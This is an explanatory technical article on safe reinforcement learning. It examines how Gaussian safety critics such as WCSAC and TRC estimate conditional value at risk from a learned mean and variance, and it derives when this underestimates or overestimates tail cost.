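# Gaussian approximation of accumulated cost in safe reinforcement learning, and when it underestimates tail risk

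## Limiting the worst episodes instead of the average one

Safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains agents to do a task while keeping harm within a limit. Some methods limit the average cost of an agent's worst episodes. Measuring that average directly takes a lot of data. The Gaussian approximation avoids this by learning only the mean and variance of the accumulated cost, then computing the average for the worst episodes as if the cost followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). The size of the error depends on the true shape of the distribution.

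### Rewards, costs and a budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher the better the step served the task. The policy is the rule for picking actions. It is often stochastic, meaning that it assigns a probability to each action and the agent draws one. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, such as a time limit. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

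*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) follows an earlier proposal by Ray, Achiam and Amodei to separate safety from reward. The environment returns both a reward and a safety cost, which in many tasks is 1 for a step with an unsafe contact and 0 for any other step. For a robot that should reach a goal quickly without hitting anything, a designer could instead subtract a penalty for each collision from the reward, but would then have to guess the penalty that strikes the right balance between speed and safety.

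The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function, a distribution of starting states and a budget d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action only, and not on what came before.) The standard problem is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards among those with

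E[sum of costs] ≤ d.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses benchmark tasks in which an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the cost limit d is 25, so a policy meets the limit if it averages at most about 25 violations per episode.

Papers switch between two versions of the sum of costs. The episode cost is the plain sum over one complete episode, and the budget normally refers to this version. Learning algorithms mostly use a discounted sum, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite over long horizons and lets the algorithm learn one prediction function for all time steps. The cost-return is the sum of costs, usually discounted, that a policy collects from a given point onward. The two versions can differ greatly. At γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps ahead counts for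 less than 1% of a collision now. Yang and colleagues therefore convert the budget d into a discounted equivalent before comparing predictions with it.

The cost of running the same policy usually differs from one episode to the next because the starting state varies, the environment responds partly by chance, and a stochastic policy chooses its actions at random. A policy therefore has a distribution of cost-returns, and a limit on the mean restricts only one feature of it.

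Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Trained policies can behave much like this. On one navigation task, theirs averaged 20 per episode overall and 204 in the worst tenth of episodes.

A limit on the mean gives some protection against high-cost episodes, but not much. Costs are never negative, so if the mean is 10, at most one episode in ten can cost 100 or more, and the 90/10 policy reaches this bound exactly. A policy whose mean cost equals the full budget of 25 could incur a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes.

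A policy that meets a constraint on expected cost can also exceed the budget often. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, describes a two-step task in which every move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, with a budget of 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the budget, but it moves twice, and so exceeds the budget, with probability 0.81. The example is a little artificial because the overshoot is only 0.05.

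*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze that shows how an agent behaves under a limit on mean cost. A short path to the goal brings more reward and, on average, less cost than a long one, but there is a small probability that a guard appears on it and the cost lands far above the budget. The long path has a fixed cost within the budget. A mean limit gives the agent no reason to take the long path, and the paper's risk-neutral agent took the short one.

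### Averaging the worst share

One alternative is to limit a quantile of the cost. The u-quantile, written F⁻¹(u), is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below with probability at least u, so at least nine in ten episodes cost no more than the 0.9-quantile. Banks have long used quantiles under the name "value at risk". Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that a quantile is only the smallest loss among the worst cases, so it stays the same however large the other losses are. For example, the 0.9-quantile of the 90/10 policy is 0, and it would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes cost 10,000 each.

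Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. It too comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed minimising it in place of value at risk. For a cost C,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

The integral is an average of the upper quantiles. For a finite sample, it is the mean cost of the highest-cost fraction α of episodes, where α is the risk level. Setting α = 0.1 averages the worst 10% of episodes, and α = 1 gives the mean over all episodes.

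For the 90/10 policy, every quantile above 0.9 equals 100, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, ten times the mean. At α = 0.2, the worst 20 of every 100 episodes include ten with zero cost, so the CVaR is 50. It falls to 25 at α = 0.4 and 10 at α = 1. With a budget of 25, the policy therefore counts as safe only if α is at least 0.4. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that CVaR changes continuously with α and never falls as α shrinks, so α can be used to set the degree of caution.

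Many papers, including both by Yang and colleagues, write CVaR not as an integral but as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above the (1 − α)-quantile. The two forms agree for continuous distributions but can disagree when many outcomes tie. The 0.9-quantile of the 90/10 policy is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the conditional form averages over all hundred episodes and gives 10, while the integral gives 100. Acerbi and Tasche explained that the error arises because the condition can include more than the chosen share of cases. Ties are common in safe reinforcement learning because costs often count unsafe steps and many episodes have none.

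The meaning of α also varies between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the confidence level, so the worst share is 1 − α and a value of 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 in the convention above. McCarthy and colleagues use both conventions. Their opening definition averages the worst α of cost-returns, while their formula for the trained model averages the quantiles from α upward and divides by 1 − α. Someone who enters 0.1 where a confidence level is expected averages the worst 90% of episodes instead of the worst 10%, which gives about 11 for the 90/10 policy.

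The tail-limited version of the problem replaces the constraint on the mean with CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. CVaR is never below the mean, so every policy that meets the new limit also meets the old one, and fewer policies qualify. In the maze, however, McCarthy and colleagues found that when the guard was rare enough, an agent trained with Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic took neither path. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost and therefore exploring too cautiously, so a tail estimate can do harm when it is too high as well as when it is too low.

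How far the worst share lies above the mean depends on the shape of the distribution, and two terms for shape matter here. Skewness measures lopsidedness. With mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the mean), it is

E[(C − μ)³] / σ³.

Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when the large deviations lie mostly above the mean. A cost distribution has a long tail when the probability of very high costs falls off slowly, so that values many standard deviations above the mean still occur occasionally. A distribution can have either property without the other. The 90/10 policy, with σ = 30, has a skewness of about 2.7 but no long tail, since no episode costs more than 100, which is three standard deviations above the mean. A symmetric distribution with long tails has a skewness of 0, provided the third moment exists.

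### How training enforces a limit

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic is an actor-critic method, meaning that it uses separate neural networks to choose actions and to evaluate them. The actor is the policy, which takes a state and outputs a distribution over actions. The reward critic takes a state and an action and predicts the sum of future rewards if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The safety critic does the same for costs.

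A critic can learn from single steps, without waiting for an episode to end. Its prediction for the current step should equal that step's cost plus γ times its prediction for the next step, and training reduces the difference between the two. The agent stores each step's state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer, and the algorithm repeatedly draws random batches from it. Reusing this data also makes training safer, because the agent needs fewer new trials and so has fewer chances to do harm while its policy is still poor.

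The budget enters through a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a problem with a constraint into one without. Write J_r for the expected reward sum of a policy π and J_c for its expected cost sum. The new problem, in the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as typical, is

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

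The multiplier λ is the safety weight, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. While predicted cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ, which penalizes costly actions more. Once predicted cost drops below d, the algorithm lowers λ and reward counts for more again. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this adjustment depends only on the gap J_c − d. A policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode has the same gap as the 90/10 policy, so the algorithm adjusts λ by the same amount for both.

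A tail-limited method replaces J_c with the predicted CVaR, which distinguishes the two policies. At α = 0.1, the first has a CVaR of 10 and the second has a CVaR of 100. The method now depends on the accuracy of the prediction, because the safety weight responds to the critic's estimate of the CVaR rather than its true value.

### Why sampling is not enough

In principle, one can estimate a policy's CVaR directly from sampled episodes. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the average of the worst share of a sample converges to CVaR as the sample grows. But this takes many episodes, because at α = 0.1 only one in ten falls in the tail, and the other nine do little more than show where the tail begins. Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, so each of their tail figures is based on only ten.

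Suppose each episode of the 90/10 policy independently costs 100 with probability 0.1. A batch of ten episodes then has no costly episodes about 35% of the time, which makes the estimated CVaR 0. With batches of 100 episodes, the estimate is below the true value of 100 in 45% of cases and averages about 88. It can never be too high, because no episode costs more than 100. Sampling therefore underestimates the risk on average here, even without any assumption about the shape of the cost distribution.

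Estimating CVaR by sampling is easier for one fixed policy and one starting point than it is during training. A safety critic needs an estimate for every state and action the agent may meet, and the policy changes with every update, so old episodes gradually stop describing it. The replay buffer helps little because it holds single steps from earlier policies and no complete episodes from the current one. These difficulties support Yang and colleagues' description of direct CVaR sampling as "excessively expensive" over long horizons.

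A mean and a variance are much easier to learn, because every episode contributes to both, but they do not determine the tail. If each episode of the 90/10 policy cost 40 more, 90 episodes would cost 40 and 10 would cost 140, with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 30 and a CVaR of 140 at α = 0.1. A policy that costs 20 in half of its episodes and 80 in the other half has the same mean and standard deviation, but its CVaR is 80. A safety critic that infers the tail from only the mean and the variance must therefore estimate the same CVaR for both policies.

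## How a Gaussian critic estimates tail risk

The Gaussian critic comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), which trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a highway. The agent received a reward for finishing quickly and −50 for a collision, with no separate safety cost. Training maximised the average of the worst share α of returns (discounted sums of rewards) instead of the average of all returns. The critic learned the return's mean and variance and computed the tail average from them with a formula for normal distributions.

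Yang and colleagues brought this critic into constrained reinforcement learning with Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC). Tang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, because the bad tail for rewards is the lower one. WCSAC adds the multiple instead, since high costs are the bad ones, and compares the result with the budget d. The journal version calls this variant WCSAC-GS to distinguish it from WCSAC-IQN, a variant it introduces with a quantile critic.

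### Learning the mean and the variance

Take a state and an action. Let C be the cost-return from there, c the cost of the present step, and C′ the cost-return from the next state and action onward, so that C = c + γC′. Write Q and V for the mean and variance of C, and Q′ and V′ for the mean and variance at the next state and action. Averaging both sides gives the rule by which an ordinary safety critic learns, the Bellman equation for the mean:

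Q = c + γ E[Q′].

The expectation runs over the states that may come next and the actions that the policy may choose in them.

To get the variance, square both sides before averaging. The cost c is a fixed number once the state and action are given, so

E[C²] = c² + 2γc E[Q′] + γ² E[C′²].

The mean square of any random quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, which turns the last term into γ² E[V′ + Q′²]. Subtracting Q² from both sides leaves

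V = c² + 2γc E[Q′] + γ² E[V′ + Q′²] − Q².

This is the recursion that Tang and colleagues prove and that WCSAC uses. It is easier to read after replacing Q² with the square of c + γE[Q′] and cancelling:

V = γ² (E[V′] + Var(Q′)).

So the variance comes from the uncertainty that remains after the next step and from the differences in expected cost between the states that step might lead to.

For the 90/10 policy, suppose that the first action has zero cost, that the episode then turns out good or bad at random, and that γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The successor's expected cost Q′ is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. No uncertainty remains in either case, so V′ is 0 and V = Var(Q′) = 0.1 × 100² − 10² = 900. This gives the correct standard deviation of 30.

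Both recursions hold for any cost distribution with finite variance, not just a normal one. They are much older than deep reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Sobel on the variance of discounted Markov decision processes.

### Comparing the prediction with its target

A neural network satisfies these equations only approximately, so training needs a measure of how far the critic's current output is from its target. Both methods use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. Its square is

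W₂² = ∫ (F₁⁻¹(u) − F₂⁻¹(u))² du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The u-quantile of a normal distribution is μ + σΦ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Putting this into the integral for two normal distributions gives

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

because Φ⁻¹(u) averages to 0 over the interval and its square averages to 1. The papers write the second term as V₁ + V₂ − 2√(V₁V₂), with matrix notation that has no effect in one dimension. It is the same quantity. So the critic's loss is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation.

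Tang and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because of a result in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017). For a fixed policy, applying the Bellman update to two different predicted distributions brings them closer in this distance, so repeated updates converge on the true distribution of returns.

WCSAC trains one network for the mean and another for the variance. Yang and colleagues explain that each network can be smaller than a joint one, and that removing the variance network leaves the conventional safety critic, which makes the two critics easy to compare. Tang and colleagues use a single network with two outputs and pass the variance output through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), to keep it positive.

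If the mean and variance are exact, the loss is zero whatever the true shape of the distribution. The Gaussian assumption then causes error only at the last step, when the critic converts these moments into a CVaR.

### From two numbers to a CVaR

All normal distributions have the same shape up to shifting and stretching. The average of the worst share α therefore lies a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean, and that number depends only on α. For the standard normal, with density φ, the worst share begins at the (1 − α)-quantile. Integrating xφ(x) from there upward gives φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), and dividing by α turns the integral into an average. The closed form is then

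CVaR_α = Q + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] × √V.

The factor in square brackets is the Gaussian multiplier. It is 0 at α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean, and rises to 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.755 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01.

At α = 0.1, the formula gives the 90/10 policy a CVaR of 10 + 1.755 × 30, or about 63, but the true value is 100. The standardised tail mean, which is the distance from the mean to the CVaR in standard deviations, is 90/30 = 3 for this policy, while the formula uses 1.755. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. It gives about 103 for both policies with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, which is too low for the one whose true CVaR is 140 and too high for the one whose true CVaR is 80.

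*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* instead prints the multiplier as φ(α)/Φ(α), which treats α as a position on the horizontal axis of the bell curve rather than as a probability. At α = 0.1 this gives 0.74 instead of 1.755, and at α = 1, where the multiplier should be 0, it gives 0.29. This may well be a slip of notation, since φ/Φ evaluated at Φ⁻¹(α) would be correct, and Yang and colleagues print the correct version. But anyone who implements the formula as printed in the 2019 paper would get a CVaR of about 32 for the 90/10 policy, roughly half of what the Gaussian assumption implies.

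Because the closed form is smooth in Q and V, the algorithm can differentiate it with respect to the action and use the gradient to update the actor. Tang and colleagues also prove a policy-gradient theorem for CVaR, but only for a deterministic policy and environment. Since their reward depends only on the state and action, the return from a given state then has no variance, and its CVaR equals its mean. The theorem therefore covers only the case without risk, and in a random environment the update is a plausible heuristic.

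### Why use a normal distribution at all

The main reason for using a Gaussian approximation is speed. Tang and colleagues feed α into the networks as an input and draw a new value for each episode, so that one policy covers a range of risk levels. This requires CVaR at many values of α, and estimating each by sampling would be too slow. In their journal paper, Yang and colleagues call the approximation "simple and easy to implement". It requires learning only one more quantity than a conventional critic does. They also acknowledge that it can underestimate CVaR, and they sketch a distribution for which this happens even when the normal curve has the correct mean and standard deviation.

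Tang and colleagues also argue that the normal distribution is a reasonable fit, describing it as the maximum entropy distribution. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, it adds the least further information. That makes it a natural default but not a cautious one, because many distributions with the same mean and variance, including the 90/10 policy's, have a worse tail.

They also argue that the penalty for a collision is fixed at 50, so losses are bounded and the thin tails of the normal are "not terribly" restrictive. But the Gaussian formula can still be inaccurate when losses are bounded. Suppose that a manoeuvre receives a reward of 40 when it succeeds, which their reward function allows, and ends in a collision one time in ten. This is the 90/10 policy, reflected and rescaled. The mean reward is 31 and the standard deviation is 27. The worst tenth of outcomes are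 all collisions, so their mean is −50, but the Gaussian formula gives about −16.

Tang and colleagues also note that the normal curve only has to describe the return for a single state and action, so the distribution for a state as a whole can still have several peaks. This helps when the peaks come from the agent's own choice of action. In their simulator, though, other drivers yield, ignore the car or accelerate at random, so a single action can lead to either a clean turn or a crash. They suggest heavy-tailed or mixture distributions as future work.

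The driving results show that α controls how cautious the policy is. In the left-turn task, the policy collided in 15 of 100 trials at α = 1 and in none at α = 0.3 or below. When the other cars drove up to 15 metres per second faster than in training, the policy at α = 0.1 still completed every turn without a collision. It did worse in the merging task. With traffic only 5 metres per second faster than in training, it collided once in 100 trials but completed just 5 merges, while the policy at α = 0.6 collided twice and completed 90. These collision rates are weak evidence of whether the predicted CVaR was accurate, because a badly calibrated estimate can still make a car more careful as α falls.

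### When the learned variance is wrong

So far the mean and variance have been exact. A critic has to learn them, and the Wasserstein loss introduces a separate bias in the learned variance. The calculations below follow from the published equations rather than from measurements of a trained network.

The variance recursion averages over all possible next states, but a stored step in the replay buffer contains only one. Each update therefore uses a target built from a single successor:

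target = (c + γQ′)² + γ²V′ − Q².

Averaged over successors, this target equals the true variance. But the loss compares standard deviations, and the σ that minimises the average of (σ − √target)² is the average of √target. The true standard deviation is the square root of the average target. Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that this σ is at most the true standard deviation, with equality only if every successor gives the same target.

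Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states with the same expected cost. The remaining cost is certain in one state and has a standard deviation of 60 in the other. With c = 0 and γ = 1, the variance targets are 0 and 3,600. The true variance is 1,800, which gives a standard deviation of 42.4, but the loss is smallest at a standard deviation of 30, the average of 0 and 60. A larger batch does not help, because the loss takes the square root of each target before averaging. A squared error between variances would have its minimum at 1,800.

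Under the 90/10 policy, the target is 100² − 10² = 9,900 when the bad successor comes up and 0 − 10² = −100 when the good one does. The average is 900, which is correct, but −100 has no real square root, and the loss as printed has no rule for this case. The obvious choice is to replace negative targets with 0. The learned standard deviation is then 0.1 × √9,900 = 9.95 instead of 30. This gives a CVaR of 27.5 at α = 0.1, compared with 63 from the Gaussian formula with the correct variance and a true value of 100. With a budget of 25, the estimate of 27.5 makes the policy look only slightly too risky.

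Making the accident rarer and worse does not change this estimate. If a fraction p of episodes cost K and the rest cost nothing, the learned standard deviation is pK√(1 − p²), which is close to the mean, pK, when p is small. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is then about 2.75 times the mean, however severe the accident. For a cost of 1,000 in one episode in a hundred, the mean is again 10 and the estimate again 27.5, while the true CVaR is still 100. The Gaussian formula with the correct standard deviation of 99.5 would give about 185. The Gaussian assumption alone would therefore overestimate the CVaR here, but the learned standard deviation is so small that the critic underestimates it.

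The bias can also be upward. Jensen's inequality guarantees an underestimate only if no target is negative, and replacing negative targets with 0 raises the average target (from 900 to 990 for the 90/10 policy). Suppose a policy's remaining cost is 40 or 60 with equal probability. The mean is then 50, the standard deviation is 10, and the targets are 1,100 and −900. Clipping raises the −900 to 0, so the learned standard deviation is half of √1,100, or 16.6. The estimated CVaR is therefore 79, although the remaining cost never exceeds 60.

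More generally, let the next step settle the remaining cost at a low value L or a high value H, with probability p of the high one and mean μ. The clipped loss multiplies the true standard deviation by

√( p(H + μ) / (H − L) ).

The factor is above 1 when the usual cost is large compared with the spread, and below 1 when the bad outcome is rare and far above the usual cost. Unfortunately, rare, high-cost accidents are the usual reason for limiting CVaR.

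Errors in the learned mean also affect the variance estimate, because its target is a difference between squares. In the 40/60 example, suppose the critic has the successors right but estimates the present mean as 51 instead of 50. This 2% error lowers the average target by 51² − 50² = 101, from the true variance of 100 to −1.

Wasserstein losses estimated from samples are known to be biased. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, whose convergence result motivated the choice of distance, show in the same paper that the expected sample loss is an upper bound on the true loss and can have a different gradient. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) proves that minimising the sample loss can lead to the wrong distribution, and that for any sample size there is a random quantity whose best fit under this loss has no randomness. In image generation, *Wasserstein GANs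 Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) similarly finds that for high-dimensional data, a batch of copies of the mean is on average closer to a random batch of real data than a second random batch is.

The Gaussian critic avoids the most extreme form of this. If it compared its bell curve only with the distribution at the sampled successor, the target for the 90/10 policy would be a fixed value of 100 or 0, and the learned standard deviation would be 0. The variance recursion includes the differences between successors through the terms Q′² and Q², but the square roots in the loss partly remove them. No published work seems to measure the size of this reduction in a trained Gaussian safety critic. It would depend on how the code treats negative targets and on how the risk unfolds from step to step.

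### TRC and the mean square

*TRC* (trust region conditional value at risk; Kim and Oh, 2022) uses the same closed form but gets the variance differently. It is an on-policy method, so each update uses fresh episodes from the current policy instead of old steps from a replay buffer. Each update looks for the best new policy within a small distance of the old one (the trust region) whose predicted CVaR stays within the limit. Kim and Oh preferred this to a safety weight because Lagrange multipliers can oscillate and make training unstable.

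Instead of a variance, TRC learns a cost-square function S, the expected square of the cost-return from a given state. Its recursion is the one for E[C²] above, before the subtraction of Q²:

S = E[c² + 2γcQ′ + γ²S′].

Costs are never negative, so neither are these targets. TRC then averages over starting states to get the expected cost J_c and the expected squared cost J_s, and puts the standard deviation √(J_s − J_c²) into the closed form. Unlike WCSAC's variance, which describes the cost-return from one given state and action, this variance includes differences between starting states.

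Kim and Oh justify the Gaussian assumption on the grounds that estimating CVaR from samples is demanding. The assumption also helps their trust-region method, which must predict how the constraint will change when the policy changes slightly. J_c and J_s are both expectations, for which such predictions exist or are fairly easy to derive, and the Gaussian formula makes CVaR a smooth function of the two. The paper's main theorem uses this to give an upper bound on the Gaussian expression for the new policy's CVaR. This is a bound on the actual CVaR only if the cost-return is normally distributed.

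The loss for the cost-square function also compares square roots, so Jensen's inequality applies again, but without clipping. For the 90/10 policy, the target is 10,000 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean square is 1,000. But the loss is smallest when √S = 0.1 × 100 = 10, which gives S = 100. This is the square of the mean, so the implied variance is 0 and the estimated CVaR equals the mean, 10. As with WCSAC, these values are calculated from the printed loss, not observed in an experiment.

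Whether it affects the constraint depends on how an implementation computes J_s. The paper also derives a formula that needs only the sampled costs and the learned mean:

J_s = E[ Σ γ²ᵗ (c_t² + 2γ c_t Q_{t+1}) ],

where the sum runs over the time steps t of an episode and Q_{t+1} is the expected cost-return from the next state. No square root appears in it, and for the 90/10 policy it gives the correct value of 1,000. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, use this formula on fresh episodes from the current policy. Their method reuses old data from a replay buffer to improve the policy, with weights that correct for the difference between the old policies and the new one. It keeps the Gaussian assumption and the closed form unchanged. The learned cost-square function still enters the estimate of how a change of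 policy would change J_s, so the bias could weaken the pressure to reduce variance even when the current value of J_s is right.

On navigation tasks with three simulated robots, TRC met the limit and scored higher than the methods it was compared with, and a real wheeled robot completed ten runs without hitting an obstacle. But Kim and Oh also used the Gaussian formula to calculate the CVaR of the finished policies from the mean and variance of the measured violations, so their reported values cannot show whether the formula was accurate. In one task, violations per step averaged 0.003 and the CVaR at α = 0.125 was 0.017, against a limit of 0.025. The formula's multiplier for that α is 1.647, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0085, nearly three times the mean. A normal distribution with those values would put roughly a third of its probability below zero, although a count of violations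 cannot be negative.

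## When the Gaussian formula reports too little risk, and when too much

Even if the critic learns the mean and variance exactly, without the biases just described, the CVaR it reports can be wrong because the true cost-return may not follow a normal distribution. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a figure captioned "Unreliability of Gaussian approximation", which also appears in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), an extended abstract of the journal paper. The figure shows the true cost distribution above the normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Both the (1 − α)-quantile and the CVaR are lower for the normal distribution.

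The figure is a sketch without numbers, and its caption describes an underestimate only "in this case". When costs are skewed, the Gaussian formula can report too little risk or too much, depending on the risk level α as well as on the distribution. For some very skewed costs, it gives several times the true CVaR.

### The error in standard deviations

Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the cost-return, t for its standardised tail mean at risk level α, and g for the Gaussian multiplier at the same level. The true CVaR is μ + tσ by the definition of t, and the formula gives μ + gσ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

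true CVaR − Gaussian CVaR = σ × (t − g).

The formula underestimates risk when t is above g and overestimates it when t is below g. The error doesn't depend on the mean, and σ only sets its scale. Adding a fixed cost to every episode or changing the units of cost leaves t and g unchanged, so the sign of the error depends only on α and the shape of the distribution. The same identity holds for TRC, because Kim and Oh use the same closed form.

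The two policies with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30 have different values of t. At α = 0.1, t is 3 for the policy whose accumulated cost is either 40 or 140, and 1 for the policy whose accumulated cost is either 20 or 80. Since g = 1.755, the Gaussian formula reports too little risk for the first policy and too much for the second.

### How large the error can be

No distribution has a standardised tail mean above √((1 − α)/α). To see why, split the outcomes into the worst share α and the rest, and let the worst share average a above the overall mean. Deviations from the mean cancel, so the rest must average αa/(1 − α) below it. The total variance is at least the variance between these two group averages:

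σ² ≥ αa² + (1 − α) × (αa/(1 − α))² = αa²/(1 − α).

Rearranging gives a/σ ≤ √((1 − α)/α), and a/σ is the standardised tail mean.

Equality requires that costs do not vary within either group, so the cost must take one high value with probability α and one low value otherwise. The 90/10 policy fits this description at α = 0.1, so no distribution with the same mean and variance has a higher CVaR at that level.

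*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues, 2021) derives the same limit from a general result about risk measures that are weighted averages of quantiles. The limit gives a worst-case CVaR of μ + σ√((1 − α)/α). *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) shows that the same two-value distribution is also the worst case for the quantile. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (2016) notes that worst-case formulas of this type closely resemble a mean plus a weighted standard deviation. The Gaussian formula also has this form, so it differs from the worst case only in the multiplier on σ.

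Nguyen and colleagues also give the limits for symmetric distributions and for symmetric distributions with a single peak:

| α | Gaussian multiplier | Largest t, any distribution | Largest t, symmetric | Largest t, symmetric with one peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.11 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 4.36 | 3.16 | 2.98 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 | 7.07 | 6.67 |

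At α = 0.5, the formula misses at most a fifth of the distance from the mean to the true CVaR. It can miss 41% at α = 0.1 and 73% at α = 0.01. The error grows because the Gaussian multiplier increases slowly as α shrinks, while the largest possible multiplier increases roughly as 1/√α.

The last two columns show that the formula can be too low even without skewness. A policy that costs 50 in 80% of episodes, 0 in 10% and 100 in 10% has a symmetric cost distribution with a standard deviation of 22.4. The formula gives a CVaR of 89 at α = 0.1, while the true value is 100.

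The formula can overestimate CVaR by at most gσ, because CVaR is never below the mean. At α = 0.1, the formula can be up to 1.245σ too low or almost 1.755σ too high. The largest possible overestimate is bigger than the largest possible underestimate when α is above about 0.06. Below that level the reverse is true, and at α = 0.01 the formula can be 7.3σ too low but only 2.7σ too high.

For a given cost distribution, the error cannot have the same sign at every risk level. Let F⁻¹ be the quantile function of the cost and G⁻¹ that of the normal distribution with the same mean and variance, let S be their sum, and let e(α) be the true CVaR minus the Gaussian one. Because the means are equal, the difference between the two variances is the integral of (F⁻¹ − G⁻¹) × S, and integration by parts turns this into

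Var(cost) − Var(normal) = ∫ (1 − u) e(1 − u) dS(u), with u running from 0 to 1.

The left side is 0. On the right, S rises throughout, so every error has a positive weight, and the weighted errors can add up to 0 only if some errors are positive and some negative, or if all are 0. Therefore, unless the cost is exactly normal, the formula is too low at some risk levels and too high at others. For the distribution in Yang and colleagues' figure, the same two curves would show an overestimate at some other α.

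### Exponential costs

The exponential distribution is a simple model of a skewed cost, with a density that falls steadily as the cost increases. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) gives its standard deviation, which equals the mean, and its u-quantile, which is the mean times −ln(1 − u).

Let the mean be 1. The worst share α then starts at a cost of ln(1/α). An exponential cost that has passed some threshold exceeds it by 1 on average, wherever the threshold lies, so

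CVaR_α = 1 + ln(1/α).

The Gaussian formula gives 1 + g instead:

| α | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 3.67 | 35% low |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 23% low |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 2.75 | 17% low |
| 0.2 | 2.61 | 2.40 | 8% low |
| 0.34 | 2.08 | 2.08 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.80 | 6% high |
| 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 11% high |

The error changes sign at α ≈ 0.34, so a Gaussian critic that slightly overestimates risk at α = 0.5 will underestimate it at α = 0.1. The overestimate never exceeds about 11%, while the underestimate keeps growing as α shrinks, because ln(1/α) grows faster than g.

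In Yang and colleagues' figure, the Gaussian quantile and CVaR are both too low, but these are separate errors. For the exponential cost at α = 0.1, the Gaussian quantile is 2.28, very close to the true 2.30, but the Gaussian CVaR is 17% too low. At α = 0.2, the Gaussian quantile is too high, at 1.84 instead of 1.61, while the CVaR is still too low. The 90/10 policy is a more extreme case, with a true 0.9-quantile of 0 and a Gaussian one of 48, while the Gaussian CVaR is 37 below the true value. A Gaussian critic that correctly predicts where the worst tenth of costs begins may therefore still be wrong about the average within that tenth.

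A good overall fit does not guarantee an accurate CVaR either. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that a quantile critic's CVaR error is at most the root mean square error of its quantiles divided by √α. The same inequality holds for any pair of distributions, so it also applies to a Gaussian critic, where the root mean square error is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and the normal one. For the exponential cost this distance is 0.44, so the CVaR error can be at most 1.39 at α = 0.1 and 4.4 at α = 0.01. The actual errors are 0.55 and 1.94, so the bound is loose, but its 1/√α factor shows why a small overall mismatch can become a large CVaR error when α is small.

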